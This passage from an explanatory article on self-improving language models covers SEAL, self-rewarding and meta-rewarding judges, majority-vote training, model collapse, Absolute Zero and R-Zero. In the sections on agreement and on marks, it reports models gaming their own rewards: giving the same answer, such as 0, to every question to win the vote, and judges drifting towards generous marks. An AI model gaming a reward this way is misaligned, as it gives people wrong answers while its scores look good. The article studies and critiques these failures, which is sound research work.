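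In this experiment, a self-edit is a short form that the model fills in. The model chooses which of four kinds of extra examples to include and whether the loss covers all tokens or only the answer tokens. It also sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. These settings matter a lot, as the learning rate did in the toy model with two weights.

The team used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion weights, and ran one round of the outer loop on 11 puzzles. The model wrote 15 self-edits for each puzzle, and the program kept those that led to a correct answer within 375 training steps. The whole process took two to three hours. For the test, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles, for a total of 40 attempts.

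| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no change to the weights | 0% |
| Self-edits without the outer loop | 20% |
| SEAL | 72.5% |
| Settings that people had worked out by hand | 100% |

The rise from 8 successes in 40 to 29 in 40 is large, but the test was easy. The team chose all 19 puzzles because this model could solve them with good settings, so the perfect score for the hand-made settings is unsurprising. Those settings were also the same for every puzzle, so the model may have learned one sensible default instead of how to choose settings for each puzzle. Zweiger and colleagues argue that a small training set is enough for learning a fixed self-edit.

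Even on that reading, the model learned to operate part of its own update procedure. It found by trial and error which learning rates work, but it could not calculate from its weights why they work.

### What the model supplied and what people supplied

SEAL restricts self-edits to data and settings for a fixed update procedure, so the model did not write or change any of the code that ran or trained it. A self-edit could in principle be any program, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out. VentureBeat's *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL* reports that when the revised paper appeared, one enthusiast on X in effect described SEAL as a seed AI, writing that MIT had built an AI that "can rewrite its own code to get smarter".

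| Part of the process | Knowledge experiment | ARC experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | People | People |
| Prompt that fixes the form of the self-edit | People | People |
| Training data | The model, plus the original passage in some runs | Functions that people wrote and the model switched on or off |
| Learning rate and number of passes | People | The model |
| Test questions and correct answers | People | People |
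| Update procedure | People | People |
| Rule for rewarding self-edits | People | People |

The correct answers are probably the most important human contribution, because they make the test an external check. Without them, the program could still train a copy of the model on each self-edit, but it could not identify which copy had learned the most. Zweiger and colleagues count this dependence among SEAL's main limits, since most text does not come with questions and answers. They suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context, which would move SEAL towards models that judge themselves.

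The team also points out that the writer and the learner can be different models. A teacher model could write self-edits for a student model and be rewarded for the student's progress. The two loops would not have to change, because the writer never used privileged access to the learner's weights. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* mentions a related plan to have several language models train each other.

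### Forgetting and cost

The team also tested whether a model remembers what it learned earlier as it keeps learning. They gave it a series of passages, updated it with a new self-edit after each one, and retested it on all the earlier passages. Its scores on those passages gradually fell with more updates, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Its performance did not collapse completely, but the test covered only eight updates.

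This is the same problem the toy model had with its second question, on a larger scale. The outer loop did not reward self-edits for leaving old knowledge intact. The team suggests penalising self-edits that lower scores on earlier tasks, which would be easy to add to the reward but require more testing after every update. Pari told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which SEAL's inner loop uses.

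Testing a self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the program has to fine-tune a whole model and then question it. In most reinforcement learning for language models, a program can score an answer almost instantly, for example by comparing it with a known solution. Larger models will need more computation to test, though Pari said they were also better at writing useful self-edits. He also said the team had not yet tested whether the skill carries over to entirely new subject areas or other model designs. MIT EECS reports the view that fully deployed self-adapting models "are still far off".

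### Later studies

Tang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, repeated SEAL's 200-passage test with far more data. They used the same 974 questions and the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, which again wrote its own training text. The model scored 58.2 percent with SEAL's five samples per passage and 70.7 percent with 27, so a good part of the apparent limit of self-written data came from using too little of it.

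Their own method, SPA, has no outer loop. People wrote seven fixed prompts based on research into how humans learn, and the model answered each prompt many times for every passage. The prompts included requests for key concepts, a mind map, case studies, a discussion between two readers and an explanation in the style of a teacher. At the largest scale, this produced 3,200 samples per passage and about 120 million tokens in total, 4,000 times as much text as the passages. SPA then scored 91.3 percent, while SEAL levelled off at 74.2 percent with the same amount of data.

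Tang and colleagues blame a loss of diversity. SEAL's outer loop keeps the best of every five self-edits and trains the model to write more like it. This helps when the model will write only a few self-edits per passage. When it writes thousands, many of them probably repeat the same content in similar wording, and the model learns little from more of them. SPA's prompts force some variety, and SPA does not need the training questions and answers that SEAL uses to compute its rewards.

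These results strengthen the case that a model can learn from text it wrote itself, since a small model went from answering about a third of the questions correctly to about nine in ten. But seven prompts written by people did better than training the model to write that text, which weakens the case for such training, at least in this form. Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that developers will have trained their models on all public human-written text by 2028, and propose a version of SEAL that writes fresh data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The comparison matters for this proposal because pretraining needs enormous amounts of varied text, and SEAL's advantage disappeared as the amount of text grew.

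Other researchers have tried to avoid running the outer loop for every new subject. Tang and colleagues (2026) describe PaST, a method that extracts a "skill vector", a list of numbers, from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on a small set of texts. PaST then adds the vector to the model that will write the new training data, which transfers the skill by simple arithmetic, much as a LoRA does.

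*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a model to propose improvements without testing every proposal in a training run. A program first carries out some proposed improvements and records the results. A separate model then predicts how much each new proposal would help, and the proposing model learns from these predictions. The reward rules discourage repetition by giving a proposal no more than zero if it repeats an earlier one from the same group. They also penalize proposals that change nothing. The weakness of this method is that if the predictor overrates some kind of change, the proposing model will learn to suggest that change whether or not it works.

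## Can a model supply its own rewards?

SEAL can rank self-edits only because people wrote the test questions and the answers. Much of what people ask a language model, such as how to word a letter of complaint, has no answer key. For these requests, developers usually pay people to compare answers and train a separate reward model to predict their choices. They then freeze the reward model and train the language model to score well on it. With self-rewards, the language model being trained scores its own answers, replacing the separate reward model.

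Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic, was an early step towards models that supply their own rewards. People wrote a list of principles, and a language model used them to criticise and revise its own answers and to choose the better of two answers. Anthropic then trained a reward model on those choices. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University point out that this reward model was still separate and fixed. They used a single model to answer and to judge, so that a round of training might also improve its judging for the next.

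### A model that marks its own answers

The team started with Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer. They kept a marking example only if it ranked the answers in the same order as people had. This ordinary fine-tuning was the first of three iterations.

1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones. In the main experiments a fixed Llama 2 chat model did this, though the model in training can do it too.
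2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model marks each answer out of five, three times over, and a program averages the marks. A written rubric awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The program pairs the answer with the highest mark and the answer with the lowest, and drops the pair if the marks are equal.
5. The program trains the model on the pairs.

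For the last step the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. For a prompt *x* with a winning answer *y_w* and a losing answer *y_l*, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability given by a frozen copy that the program saved before the round. The first logarithm measures how much training has raised the winning answer's probability, and the second does the same for the losing answer. σ is the function that turned the toy model's logit into a probability. The loss applies it to the difference between the two logarithms, and a small result means a large loss. The constant β, which was 0.1 here, controls how closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy. With a small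 β, the model has to move a long way from the copy before the loss levels off.

At the start of a round the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss falls to about 0.63. The marks do not appear in the formula, so a pair with marks of 5 and 1 changes the weights in the same way as a pair with marks of 2 and 1. Even when both answers are bad, the one with the higher mark is treated as the winner.

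The team measured progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. They also checked how often the model ranked pairs of answers the same way people did.

| Iteration | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people's rankings | Average length of answers (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fine-tuning only) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
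| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became a better judge as well as a better writer, although neither self-rewarding round included new examples of marking. Yuan and colleagues suggest that marking by a rubric is one more instruction to follow, and that the model improved at following instructions in general. But the two self-rewarding rounds raised agreement by only 3 points, after the marking examples in iteration 1 had raised it from 65.1 to 78.7 percent.

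The win rates are also hard to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length, and human and AI judges tend to favour long answers. The loop also had outside help. People wrote the rubric, and switching to another with the same five-point scale lowered agreement with people from 65.1 to 26.6 percent in a version of the model that had not been trained to mark answers. The team also used Claude 2, another company's model, to compare successive versions during training and choose a good one to stop at.

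Mathematics improved least. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score fell from 60.3 percent after iteration 1 to 57.7 percent after iteration 3. The team concluded that self-rewarding mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has.

### Training the judge

DPO trains the answers directly and improves the judging only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore added a third role, in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and chooses the better one. The program then trains the model on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of answers. Over four rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 22.9 to 39.4 percent on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. Without the third role it reached 35.5 percent, so most of the gain came from ordinary self-rewarding with a rule that favoured shorter answers.

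In the third role, the model soon came to strongly favor generous marks. When two judgments had different marks, it chose the higher one 63 percent of the time at first and 98 percent of the time after one round of training. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and its improved agreement with people did not last through the later rounds. Adding a fourth role to check the third would probably not have solved this, because the same weights would have filled that role too.

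DPO also provides a second way to score answers, which needs no prompt. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) shows how much training has raised an answer's probability, so it works as a reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo et al., 2025) compared this implicit reward with the model's written judgments in a self-rewarding Mistral-7B. The two disagreed on about half of all pairs of answers, the rate expected by chance.

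The team penalised such disagreements and trained the model only on pairs where both judges chose the same winner. Over three rounds, the length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8 to 24.9 percent. With plain self-rewarding, it rose from 10.7 to 12.6 percent, then fell back to 10.7. With the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct, plain self-rewarding raised the ordinary win rate from 16.1 to 28.4 percent, but the answers nearly doubled in length, and the length-corrected win rate rose only from 23.5 to 24.0 percent. Longer answers may also explain some of the original gain with Llama 2.

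Maths needs a different kind of judgment because one wrong step can ruin a long solution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* that GPT-4o's agreement with people was only 0.32 on a scale up to 1 when it marked whole solutions, but 0.88 when it compared single steps. In their method, the model writes six candidates for each step, compares them in pairs and continues from the best. The program then applies DPO to the best and worst candidates.

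With a 72-billion-weight Qwen model, the average score on six maths tests rose from 55.9 to 60.6 percent, while with plain self-rewarding it fell from 57.1 to 55.8. About four-fifths of the 4.7-point gain came from two small competition tests, on which the model solved eight more problems out of 70, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The model picked the better step 95.6 percent of the time both before and after the self-rewarding rounds, so its judging did not improve. It had learned to judge from examples that the team made with OpenAI's o1 and a reward model trained on labelled steps.

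### Votes and confidence

When a question has a short final answer, a model can reward itself by comparing its own answers, without writing a judgment of them. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and gives each response a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise.

A vote among a model's answers can be right even when most of the answers are wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in 12 of 32 attempts and its 20 mistakes all give different answers. The correct answer wins with 12 votes, since each wrong answer gets only one. Training on the winning answer teaches the model to reliably give an answer it used to give about a third of the time. This depends on the mistakes being scattered. If 15 of the 20 mistakes give the same wrong answer, that answer wins, and training makes the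 correct one rarer.

The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, an American maths competition, from 12.9 percent to about 40 percent when the model trained on the same questions without their answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell by 4.8 percent of its starting value. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly reports that the method helped a lot on tasks that already suited the model, such as maths for Qwen, but raised a Qwen model's score on one group of tasks only from 1.5 to 1.8 percent.

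Other methods reward confidence. Intuitor, from 2025, gives a response a higher reward when the model puts most of its probability for each next word on a few candidates. The method needs only one response to compute this reward, and it also works for text without a short final answer. As with voting, the reward is useful only if the model tends to be right when it is confident.

According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have still not settled when training without known answers works. Some gains may not come from the self-reward, since studies the paper cites found that models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, or do well because test questions had leaked into their earlier training data.

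### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues ran majority-vote training for much longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each problem 32 times and compared the results with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses the correct answers. With two of the three sets of training problems, the self-rewarded model roughly doubled its original score on new competition problems and did about as well as the model trained on correct answers.

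The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. The self-rewarded model's score at first rose about as fast as that of the model trained on correct answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the other model kept improving. As the score collapsed, the self-reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The same thing happened when the team trained for longer on one of the easier sets.

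A model can make its 32 answers agree by solving the problem or by always giving the same answer, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller Qwen model doing the latter on two science questions, one about preparing a sugar solution and one about the maximum speed of a wheel. The model worked out the correct result each time, 68.4 grams for the sugar solution, and then gave 0 as its final answer. All its responses agreed on 0, so it received the full reward.

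Training with the same reward cannot get a model out of this state. Training raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their question and lowers the probability of those that score below it. When every response earns a 1, the average is also 1, so nothing changes. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, for a single question, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 under a majority-vote reward, whether or not that answer is right.

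Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model gives the same answer to every problem when this is easier than learning to solve them. Consistent with this, training on only the easiest third of DAPO ran for three passes over the data without collapsing. To find the easy problems without knowing the answers, the team could choose those on which the model's votes agreed most. Training also stayed stable when the original model cast all the votes before training began. The model could then no longer raise its reward by changing its votes, though it still learned any mistakes in the original ones.

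Training on a small test set did not collapse in the same way. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model quickly settled on one answer for nearly every problem. There was then little left to reward, and the weights stopped changing much. However, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that stopped solving some problems during training, even though most of its first attempts at them had been right. The paper attributes this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

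Newer methods require agreement between answers to related questions, or intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### A proof that self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to explain mathematically why repeated self-rewarding can improve a model. They define the reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it:

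r(y|x) = log π(y|x)

Each round trains the new model to earn a high reward while staying close to the old one. If these two aims have equal weight, training would ideally square every probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. A model that gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4 would then give A about 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three, whether or not A is correct.

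The team measures a model's initial uncertainty by κ₀, the average of 1/p over all prompts, where *p* is the probability of the model's favourite answer. If *p* is always 0.5, κ₀ is 2, and if *p* is always 0.01, κ₀ is 100. In the worst case, a single round of training on *n* examples leaves the model without a clear favourite on a share of prompts that grows with √(κ₀/n). The main theorem concerns *T* rounds. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it states that

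share of prompts where p ≤ 1 − δ  ≲  (1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

where *p* now refers to the trained model. The left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the model is still unsure, with δ setting how much doubt is acceptable. More examples reduce the bound in proportion to 1/√n. The second term in the brackets carries the effect of a poor starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

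The theorem has three main assumptions. The ideal updated model must be among those that training can produce. The model's most probable answer must have probability at least *c* on every prompt in every round, and it must lead the second most probable answer by at least a fixed margin γ. Requiring a minimum probability *c* greatly weakens the theorem. Since this minimum also applies to the starting model, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, so the term for a poor start is never larger than the term beside it. Extra rounds can therefore improve this bound by at most a factor of two. They may help more in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

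A more basic limit is that the theorem is about the model's most probable answer, which need not be correct. A model that answers 0 to every question with complete certainty satisfies the guarantee. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their reward also differs from the one in the original experiments, where the model marked answers by a written rubric and could give a low mark to an answer it was likely to write. The proof therefore explains how a self-rewarding model becomes consistent, but not why Llama 2's answers got better.

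### What the marks measure

A self-reward is a model's rating of text, computed without looking at the model's weights. In the methods above, the model rates the text before training on it, whereas SEAL tests a copy that has already trained on the text. The self-reward shows which answer the current model prefers, but not how training on that answer will affect other answers.

This is still useful when a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one, or when its correct answers agree and its mistakes vary. The reward then selects the better answers the model already produces, and the optimiser makes them more common. It probably won't correct a mistake that most of the answers share. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will probably answer "Sydney", and a reward based on majority vote, confidence or the model's own grading will probably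 favour that answer over "Canberra".

A model could also mark its answers again after an update to check whether the update helped, but the update changes how it marks as well as how it answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports an experiment in which successive versions of the judge marked answers from the original Llama model. After two rounds of training, the average mark had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although the model that wrote the answers had not changed. Keeping the old judge would make marks from before and after the update comparable, but would also preserve its errors.

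A small external check can catch a failure that the self-reward does not reveal. In the DAPO experiment, the self-reward was rising fastest just as the model stopped solving problems. Shafayat and colleagues found that setting aside 1 percent of the problems, about 174, with their correct answers was enough to stop training close to its best point.

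## Where does new ability come from when the data is self-made?

When self-training works, a model ends up doing something it could not reliably do before, although it wrote the training data itself. The writing alone cannot explain this. Suppose a model samples an answer *y* from its own distribution p, and the training program then raises log p(y), as ordinary fine-tuning does. Averaged over every answer the model might have written, the gradient is

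E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ p(y) · ∇p(y) / p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to 1, so changing the weights doesn't change their sum. Pushes towards some answers therefore exactly cancel pushes towards others.

Suppose a model answers A or B with probability 0.5 each, and training changes its logit *z* directly. With a learning rate of 1, training on "A" raises *z* by 0.5 and training on "B" lowers it by 0.5. The model writes each answer half the time, so the average change in *z* is zero. The average is also zero if p(A) is 0.9, because nine samples in ten raise *z* by 0.1 and the tenth lowers it by 0.9.

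Now suppose a program checks the answers and throws away every B. The remaining samples all raise *z* by 0.5. One step takes p(A) from 0.5 to about 0.62, and further steps take it close to 1. The model wrote the same text in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which samples the program kept.

### How rare answers disappear

The model can still change when the average change is zero, because a training run uses a limited number of samples. A hundred samples from the undecided model might include 55 As. A model that fits them closely then gives A a probability of 0.55, and the next round of sampling starts from there, with nothing to pull the probability back to 0.5.

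Rare answers are the most likely to be lost. An answer with a probability of 0.01 is missing from 100 samples with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the model then matches its samples exactly, the answer's probability falls to zero and the model can never write it again. If the sampling and refitting continue forever, the answer vanishes in 99 percent of runs and becomes the only answer in the other 1 percent. Its average probability over all runs is still 0.01, as the identity requires. Real networks do not match their samples this exactly, so they lose rare answers more slowly.

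In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this effect widely known under the name model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared early, and later generations wrote repetitive nonsense.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the damage came from throwing the old data away. When they kept the original data and added each generation's text to it, performance stopped getting steadily worse. In the simple case of linear regression, they showed that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last. If the data accumulates, the error grows like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first generation. Shumailov's team had also seen much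 less damage when it kept a tenth of the original text.

Developers still use synthetic text despite the risk of model collapse. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe mixing human and synthetic data as standard practice, and call a reliable check on the synthetic data one of the best protections against collapse. But keeping the original data only keeps the model from getting worse. To improve, the model needs a signal about which of its answers are good, or information it did not already have.

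### Better at checking than at writing

One possible source of signal is the model's own judgment. Self-training raises scores, even though the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that it cannot create information that is not already in the model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, attribute the gains to good answers that the model already contains but has trouble finding.

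Suppose a model begins its answer with "red" 60 percent of the time and then picks equally between two endings. The other 40 percent of the time, it begins with "blue" and always ends the same way. If it chooses the most likely word at each point, it begins with "red" and produces an answer with a probability of 0.3, even though the "blue" answer has a probability of 0.4. Finding the most probable long answer can take an impractical amount of searching, while computing the probability of a finished answer takes a single run of the model. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening" for training that shifts a model towards the answers it rates highest, so that it no longer needs the search.

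In one experiment, models wrote 50 answers to each prompt and were then fine-tuned on the most probable one. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 12 percent on logic questions, and by only 2 percent on the easier problems of GSM8K. These are percentages of the original model's accuracy when it chose the most likely word at each step. They come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate the improvement.

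According to the theory, for methods that only sample answers and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows with κ₀, the measure of initial uncertainty in Fu and colleagues' later theorem. If the model's most probable answer has a probability of one in a thousand, the program will typically have to draw about a thousand samples to get it once. That answer may still be wrong. In some of the experiments, accuracy fell as the number of samples rose, partly because short answers tend to be more probable and to leave out the working.

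Song and colleagues measure directly how much a model's judgment is worth. Their generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and its check keeps 80 percent of the correct ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of the surviving answers are then correct, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered accuracy is about 17 percentage points. If the check keeps correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero, however good the answers are.

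The team measured this gap in several families of models before any instruction training. The smallest models had almost none on maths problems, even when they solved some of them. Among larger models, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with the computation spent on pretraining, at least with the better ways of checking. It also varied a great deal between tasks, as these results for Qwen-2 models show (in percent and percentage points):

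| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 13.9 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 17.0 |

Checking a trivia answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, so a model gains little by filtering its own answers. A finished sudoku is much easier to check than to produce, and the largest model could nearly triple its accuracy by filtering its own solutions. The smaller models could not even check the solutions. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of maths being checked during pretraining, but few sudokus.

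The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of training Qwen-1.5 models on maths answers they had filtered themselves. It fell at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights. Over those rounds, the models solved more problems when given one attempt but fewer when given many, probably because they could not recognise rare correct answers.

### New documents and new questions

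A document can supply facts that the model does not have. In the SEAL and SPA experiments, the model wrote its own study notes by restating facts from Wikipedia passages in a form it could learn from during training. The data-processing inequality does not rule this out, because the information comes from outside the model.

New questions can improve a model even without answers. *RemoteZero* (2026) describes a model that trains without labels on questions about images of the Earth's surface. Over six rounds on a fixed set of data, its test accuracy rose from 63.2 to 71.3 percent and then began to level off. When the training pool doubled at each stage instead, accuracy kept rising. *RemoteZero* attributes the plateau mainly to the limited data. New questions let the model apply its judgment to new cases, but they cannot help where that judgment is no better than chance.

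### Letting a program check the answers

An external check can supply a signal that the model's own judgment lacks. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined such a check with problems that the model invents. People supplied no training problems or answers. One model both poses coding tasks and solves them, and a program runs the code to determine the right answer.

Each task has three parts, a program, an input and the resulting output. For a program that doubles numbers, these might be the program, 3 and 6. The model practises on three kinds of puzzle:

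1. Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
2. Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts as correct.
3. Given a description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, it writes a program, which must also work on pairs it has not seen.

The checking program runs the code for each proposed task and accepts the task only if the code returns something, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same result twice. An accepted task may be pointless, but its answer is almost certainly right. The model then tries to solve the task several times. If *s* is the share of successful attempts, the reward for posing the task is 1 − *s*, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The only example people provided was a program that returns its input unchanged.

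The team tested the trained models on three sets of human-written coding problems and six sets of maths problems. The score weights the two subjects equally.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

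Most of the gain was in maths, which the models had not practised. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model's maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, while other models trained on human coding problems improved at maths by less than a point on average. Its overall score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people.

The released instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 46.7 on the same tests, almost exactly what the plain model scored after Absolute Zero training. This suggests that many kinds of further training may produce part of the improvement.

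Inventing good tasks also mattered less than having the answers checked. When the team trained the plain Qwen model only to solve tasks and not to pose them, it still scored 45.4. The external check came from people, who had written the Python interpreter, chosen the three kinds of puzzle and set the rules for rewards.

### When the answers come from a vote

Most subjects have no interpreter that can run a question and return the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the interpreter with a majority vote. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes maths problems, and another copy, the Solver, answers each problem ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct.

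If *p* is the share of votes for the winning answer, the Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing similar problems. It is highest when half the votes agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten votes agree, and the Solver trains on them. Then the cycle starts again.

After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven maths tests had risen from 42.6 to 49.9. Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the same model, and its average reached 46.4. A fallible signal about maths had led to a larger gain than a reliable one about code, at least over three rounds and on maths tests.

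Meanwhile, the majority-vote labels became less accurate. With GPT-4o as the judge, 79 percent were correct in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 63 percent in the third. The problems had become harder, since the first-round Solver got 59 percent right on the problems from its own round but only 47 percent on those from the third. The reward probably contributes to the decline, because it favours problems on which the vote is close. A badly worded problem with no clear answer can also split the vote.

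In a longer run with Google's Gemini as the judge, the labels were even worse. The team also tried using one model for both roles.

| Round | Maths score, two models | Correct labels | Maths score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Bad labels do not fully explain the fall in the fourth round. The model with 4 billion weights kept improving when only about half its labels were correct, whereas the one with 0.6 billion began to decline with 71 percent correct. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse, in which training only on self-made data reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases. That is plausible, since R-Zero has no original data to keep, but they did not test it directly. The self-made data still helped with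 later training. When the 4-billion model was then trained on problems with human-checked answers, it scored 2.35 points higher than a model trained on those problems alone.

Later systems have run into the same difficulty. *AERO* (2026) reports that majority-vote labels were only 35 percent correct by the fifth and last round. Its own method, in which the model corrects its answers, did considerably better, but its accuracy also fell as the problems got harder. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), by contrast, combined the model's labels with some human ones and found that the accuracy of the model's labels rose over three rounds, even though the selected problems got harder. *Agent0* (2025) still pairs a problem-setter with a solver and uses no human data, but it lets the model use software tools, which provide some information from outside the model.

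### Did training add the ability or bring it out?

Even with perfect checks, a model's scores can rise either because it has learned to do something new or because it now does more often what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with pass@k, a measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

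Training can raise a model's average score on single attempts, the usual measure, while reducing the number of problems it can solve. In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original model solves one in 30 percent of its attempts and the other in 1 percent. After training, it solves the easier problem 95 percent of the time and the harder one never. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 15.5 to 47.5 percent. With 128 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves the easier problem and has a 72 percent chance of solving the harder one, for an average of 86 percent. The trained model averages only 50 percent because it never solves the harder problem.

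Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and questions about images. Their models had learned from known answers or software tests, so bad labels did not cause it. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems. The original model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems.

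They conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind mostly makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably. They argue that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's output, can add new ways of reasoning. This fits the fact that self-training can reward only what the model happens to write, while a stronger teacher writes things the student would not.

### Why did random rewards work?

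In 2025, a team led by Rulin Shao reported that a model could improve a great deal when trained on rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, gives the team's figures: random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

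This should not happen. If a coin toss decides the reward, the average push on the weights is the average reward multiplied by the average gradient, and the average gradient is zero. One explanation is that the training algorithm stops the pushes from averaging to zero. To keep training stable, it limits how far one update can raise or lower a word's probability, often to about 20 percent of its current value. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20 percent, so the upper limit does not affect it, but a word at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. On this account, the limits make the model more likely to write what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in computer code, which helps it with maths.

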